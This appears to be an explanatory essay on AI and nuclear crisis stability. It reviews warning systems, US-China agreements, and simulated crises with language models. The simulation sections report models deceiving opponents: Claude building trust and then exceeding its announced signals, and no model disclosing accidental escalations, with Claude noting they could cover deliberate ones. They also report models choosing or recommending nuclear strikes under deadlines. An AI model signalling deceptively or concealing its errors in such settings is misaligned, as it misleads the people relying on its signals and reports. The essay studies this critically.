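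The extra minutes gained by processing a satellite image faster give people longer to think about it, but they don't reveal whether the satellite is faulty. The algorithm may have unknown faults too, because its developers have no real nuclear attacks to train it on and have to use simulated ones. People may also trust it too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants did worse at a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. Those with the aid missed events it didn't flag and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Horowitz suggests that operators might later make the opposite error, distrusting a system that has become good and ignoring it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

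The time gained can also disappear if governments use it to act instead of to think. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), an RSIS commentary by Dennis Phua, distinguishes between detecting an event and understanding it. AI can flag unusual troop movements in seconds, but leaders still have to judge whether they mean an exercise, a threat or preparations for war. Governments usually need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, so faster warnings may produce faster precautions. The other side sees these and responds, as in the example where A and B lower their thresholds in turn. The first government may then face a different, more dangerous event before it understands the original one.

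### Forces that can wait

Survivable weapons address the problem most directly because they reduce what a government loses by waiting. If enough of its submarines would survive any attack, it can wait until missiles land before deciding how to respond, even if its sensors are imperfect and its rival has promised nothing. A rival that knows this also has less reason to fear a strike based on a false alarm.

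Some ways to make forces more survivable create new risks. Bombers or submarines without crews could stay on patrol for months, which would make them harder to destroy. But if they carried nuclear weapons, there would be nobody on board to recognise a mistake. Horowitz expects most states to avoid such systems because they would weaken control. He considers Russia a major exception because it has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

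In war, no outside authority can impose a pause like the one in Chicago, so each state would have to build pauses into its own procedures. A state with vulnerable forces would take a serious risk by pausing alone. Phua suggests the more modest step of sorting possible responses in advance. Before acting on a warning, leaders would ask whether others can see the response, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments and whether it narrows their later options. A government can wake its staff, check a second sensor and prepare orders without its rival noticing. It can leave troop movements and public threats until it knows more. This wouldn't help a government with only a few minutes to save its weapons, but most crises allow more time.

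### Hotlines

In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The two governments set up a direct line in 1963, which cut the delay to minutes, but a faster line can't always show whether a message is true. If the Soviet leadership had asked Washington about the five missiles in 1983, a denial would not have changed the odds that the attack was real, because a government that had launched them would have denied it too.

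A hotline is more useful for information that the other side can check, or that is sent before anyone becomes alarmed. Advance notice also has to reach the people who read the sensors. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. If they had seen it, they could have dismissed the alarm almost at once.

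Horowitz proposes an agreement of this kind for autonomous military systems, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would share information about the systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. This would address a government's difficulty in proving that an action by its software was an accident. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime and says the original had a mild effect. States may also hesitate to reveal details that expose their capabilities or help a rival improve its own systems.

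### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries took a first step in this direction at a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' published statements. The statements match closely, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI". In both, the governments announce a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but that the Chinese statement was "light on details".

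The incident channel is therefore in writing, but the details of how it will work are not. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel's value depends largely on these details. If a Chinese company finds an American AI agent in its systems, a message that takes two days to pass through a foreign ministry is little better than none. The channel could do for governments what direct contact did for OpenAI and Hugging Face if each side's technical staff can exchange logs within an hour.

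The agreement on human control is less well documented. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

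Bessent's account leaves the scope of the agreement between Trump and Xi open. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in an interview referring first to "any military decisions" and later to launching a "major military operation". Only the first phrase would cover a drone that selects its own target. The November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi was narrower but clearer, because it concerned only control over the use of nuclear weapons.

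Neither side can easily verify the other's promise to limit autonomy in its weapons, since the degree of autonomy isn't visible from outside. The promise is still somewhat believable, because both governments want to keep control of their forces and avoid a war that neither intended. It is least believable in a crisis, when it matters most, because a state that feared losing its leaders within minutes would have a strong reason to automate its response, whatever it had said before.

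Human involvement also doesn't guarantee time for judgement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, and sees only the evidence the machine used, has little independent basis for judging whether it is right. Petrov had minutes, a second source of evidence and his own idea of what an attack would look like. An agreement could protect these conditions by requiring a minimum review time or confirmation from an independent sensor before any launch. Neither government has announced such a rule.

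## Simulated crises with AI models and AI-advised people

Researchers can test theories of deterrence by simulating crises with language models or experienced officials as players. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises at King's College London between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

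The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each had a hidden value: 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, 850 for a threat to destroy major cities and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side with the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game.

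Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until both had acted. An announcement therefore came too late to warn the opponent about the current turn and could only affect how much the opponent trusted later announcements.

### Signals, forecasts and threats

The table counts an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
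|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Action exceeded signal | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Action fell short of signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Forecast of opponent within 50 points | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Forecast at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

Claude kept to its signals in 84 percent of actions below 200 points but exceeded them in 70 percent of those between 200 and 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Part of the pattern may come from the scale's uneven spacing. Most neighbouring nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so going one step beyond an announcement there counted as deceptive, while announcing artillery exchanges (60) and then launching an all-out conventional war (100) counted as honest.

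The models' forecasts were usually reasonable but failed when an opponent changed its behaviour. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2's most extreme attacks.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and 16 games (76 percent) reached threats against cities or worse. The one game without nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2. These figures count games, and most games gave the models many chances to escalate. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post critical of the study, notes that even the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or worse in at most 11 percent of its actions.

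Opponents seldom backed down when threatened. They de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which include both threats and strikes. For tactical nuclear use or worse, Payne gives the rate as 18 percent in one place and 4 of 28 cases (14 percent) in another. Opponents also de-escalated after 27 percent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Claude's threats worked about as often as GPT-5.2's (29 and 27 percent), although GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats.

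Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. Showing this would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

### Accidents that looked like aggression

Payne added noise to the game through accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even an announcement that it was considering nuclear weapons, the software could raise that action by one to three steps. The chance was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on how high the model had judged the risk of miscalculation. Both sides saw the resulting action, but only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. This is an execution error, as in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, except that it could only make an action more aggressive.

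Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The models learned of their own accidents, and the software prompted them to consider disclosing them, but none told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias".

Staying silent after an accidental escalation made some sense under these rules because the escalation gained territory for the side that made it. That side had less reason to apologise than in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides lose from a feud. Claude's output included the point that its own accident could provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

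The accidents also make the models look more deceptive than they were. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose that action, but an accident raised it to strategic nuclear war (1,000). Payne's paper lists this turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, and presents it as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint.

If the software recorded all accidents this way, accidents could account for up to 46 of the roughly 105 actions that exceeded their signals. An opponent that saw such an action should then have put the chance of an accident at up to about 44 percent. Deceit would still have been the more likely explanation, but ruling out an accident would have been a serious mistake.

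Two of the three escalations to strategic nuclear war in Payne's study were accidental. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, and an accident raised it. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the study for including accidental escalations in its totals for each model's behaviour. Payne does state that accidents caused both wars, but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000", the level for strategic nuclear war, although the model never chose it.

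The tournament can't show how much noise contributed to escalation overall. Every game allowed accidents, and they were most likely when the models had already assessed the situation as dangerous.

### A deadline is not a short reaction window

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if a game reached its deadline, the side holding more territory won. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

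| | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. On the last turn of one game, when it was losing a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

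A deadline limits how long the other side can punish an agent afterwards. It doesn't shorten the time the agent has to react, so this result isn't evidence about speed. GPT-5.2 had as much time to reason on the last turn as on the first, and by then it had more evidence about its opponent, but it no longer had a future in which it could benefit from restraint. By contrast, a government with ten minutes to judge a missile warning has very little evidence but potentially decades of future relations at stake.

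The games without a deadline also had a known last turn, turn 40, so strict backward reasoning would have removed the value of restraint there too. GPT-5.2, like the people in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, evidently didn't reason that far back.

The two sets of games differed in more than the deadline. The games without a deadline concerned alliances and shifts in power, while those with one included a scenario in which the side that struck first would probably survive, and another in which defeat meant the end of the regime and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he therefore can't cleanly separate the effects of the deadline from those of the scenarios.

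The first-strike scenario comes closest to the problem of short warning. In it, each model read that the enemy might launch within hours and that waiting risked annihilation. In one game, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions because its intelligence had significant gaps. In another, Gemini started a strategic nuclear war on turn 4. But the models received no stream of sensor readings, and no clock ran while they reasoned, so even this scenario tested their response to a description of urgency.

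### Did the game invite escalation?

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances of winning, a split as uneven as 0 wins in 4 games and 6 wins in 8 would occur about 6 percent of the time. The change in its use of nuclear weapons is harder to attribute to chance.

The rules are a more serious problem. The more aggressive side gained territory, so any concession gave up territory, and no model ever chose one of the eight options that conceded something. Threats against cities also counted for much less until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which gave a side that wanted its threats to count a reason to use one.

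Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting steered the models. He argues that they need a recognisable setting to draw on what they have learned about strategy, and that the setting can't have determined the outcome because the three models behaved so differently in it. Those differences show that the models' own tendencies mattered, but the rules could still have pushed all three towards escalation, so the models might have escalated less if the rules had rewarded compromise.

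*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Leaders express their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them. Panda and Reddie therefore regard such games as evidence about language models rather than about how people would behave in a crisis.

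Payne agrees with AI Frontiers that nobody is about to hand nuclear decisions to language models, and a 2025 US defence law calls for keeping a human involved in such decisions. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) explains his concern that models are starting to advise human strategists and will soon influence combat decisions at lower levels. That is a reasonable answer, but the tournament tested models as leaders, and an adviser's effect also depends on what else the leader hears and how much the leader trusts the adviser.

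### Asking models for advice

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, has tested AI models as advisers. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. By changing the countries involved, they turned these into 66,473 multiple-choice questions for seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, CSIS later used these results to argue that Trump and Xi should discuss common tests for models used in crises.

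*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear scenarios. In questions about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but recommended use in less than 2 percent. Even at 2 percent per decision, a model making 12 independent decisions would use a nuclear weapon in only about a fifth of games. The number of turns therefore explains only part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95 percent.

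The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An opponent trying to predict a government that relies on such advice would face noise from the adviser, because the same facts could lead to a nuclear threat on one day but not on another.

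Jensen and colleagues also added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear recommendations by only 4 percentage points, so alarming language alone seems unlikely to explain why the model's behavior changed in Payne's deadline games.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently again in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Here a model advised a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win, and it didn't mention casualties. The table shows how often four models recommended a launch in response to English prompts, with 30 attempts in each case.

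| | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in the CSIS questions but recommended it every time in Touchent's scenario. The last round and the instruction to win probably both matter, since Payne's deadline games also had a last round and rewarded winning. But Touchent didn't vary either one. Deterrence can't explain why Opus held back when it was level or ahead, because the opponent had no means of retaliating.

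Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate in the winning position from 40 to 93 percent. When told to reason in Japanese, with the same English prompt, it launched 37 percent of the time. A government that tested a model in one language could learn little about how it would advise in another.

Earlier simulations also found unpredictable escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. A more recent Heritage Foundation simulation (2026) of a conflict over Taiwan suggested that regional nuclear use would not automatically lead to all-out nuclear war. But its researchers had trained the model on data from their own exercise with human players,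 so the results are weak independent evidence for that exercise's findings.

### How officials respond to a rival's AI

CSIS also ran crisis games with people, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience advised a nuclear-armed state whose rival was threatening a small ally. One randomly chosen group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other knew that the rival used AI but not how. The players did not know that the rival's moves followed a script that escalated in each of three rounds.

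The two groups chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic and military measures and saw similar risks of nuclear escalation, but they dealt with uncertainty differently. In the first round, players who didn't know the rival's capabilities chose moderately forceful measures 60 percent of the time, partly to test how the rival would respond, compared with 36 percent in the other group. They also recommended a significantly stronger conventional response after the rival's large conventional attack in the third round.

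Players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis. Some in the informed group considered disrupting the rival's decision systems to give people time to think. Others worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and worsen their advice. An attack meant to gain time could therefore add noise to the rival's information.

CSIS regards the results as evidence against the claim that AI inherently causes escalation. But with only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both groups also faced a rival that used AI, so the comparison tests whether players' knowledge of that AI mattered, not whether its presence or speed made the crisis worse. The games also didn't test how people respond to a model's advice, which Jensen and colleagues list as a question for future research.

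None of these simulations varied the error rate or the response time alone. Nishimoto and colleagues varied the delay between language-model agents, but in a prisoner's dilemma without observation errors. Payne has published his code, so other researchers could run each scenario with and without accidents, and with and without a time limit on each decision. If opponents knew the accident rate, such a test could also show whether models become more lenient when accidents are possible, as people did in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment.
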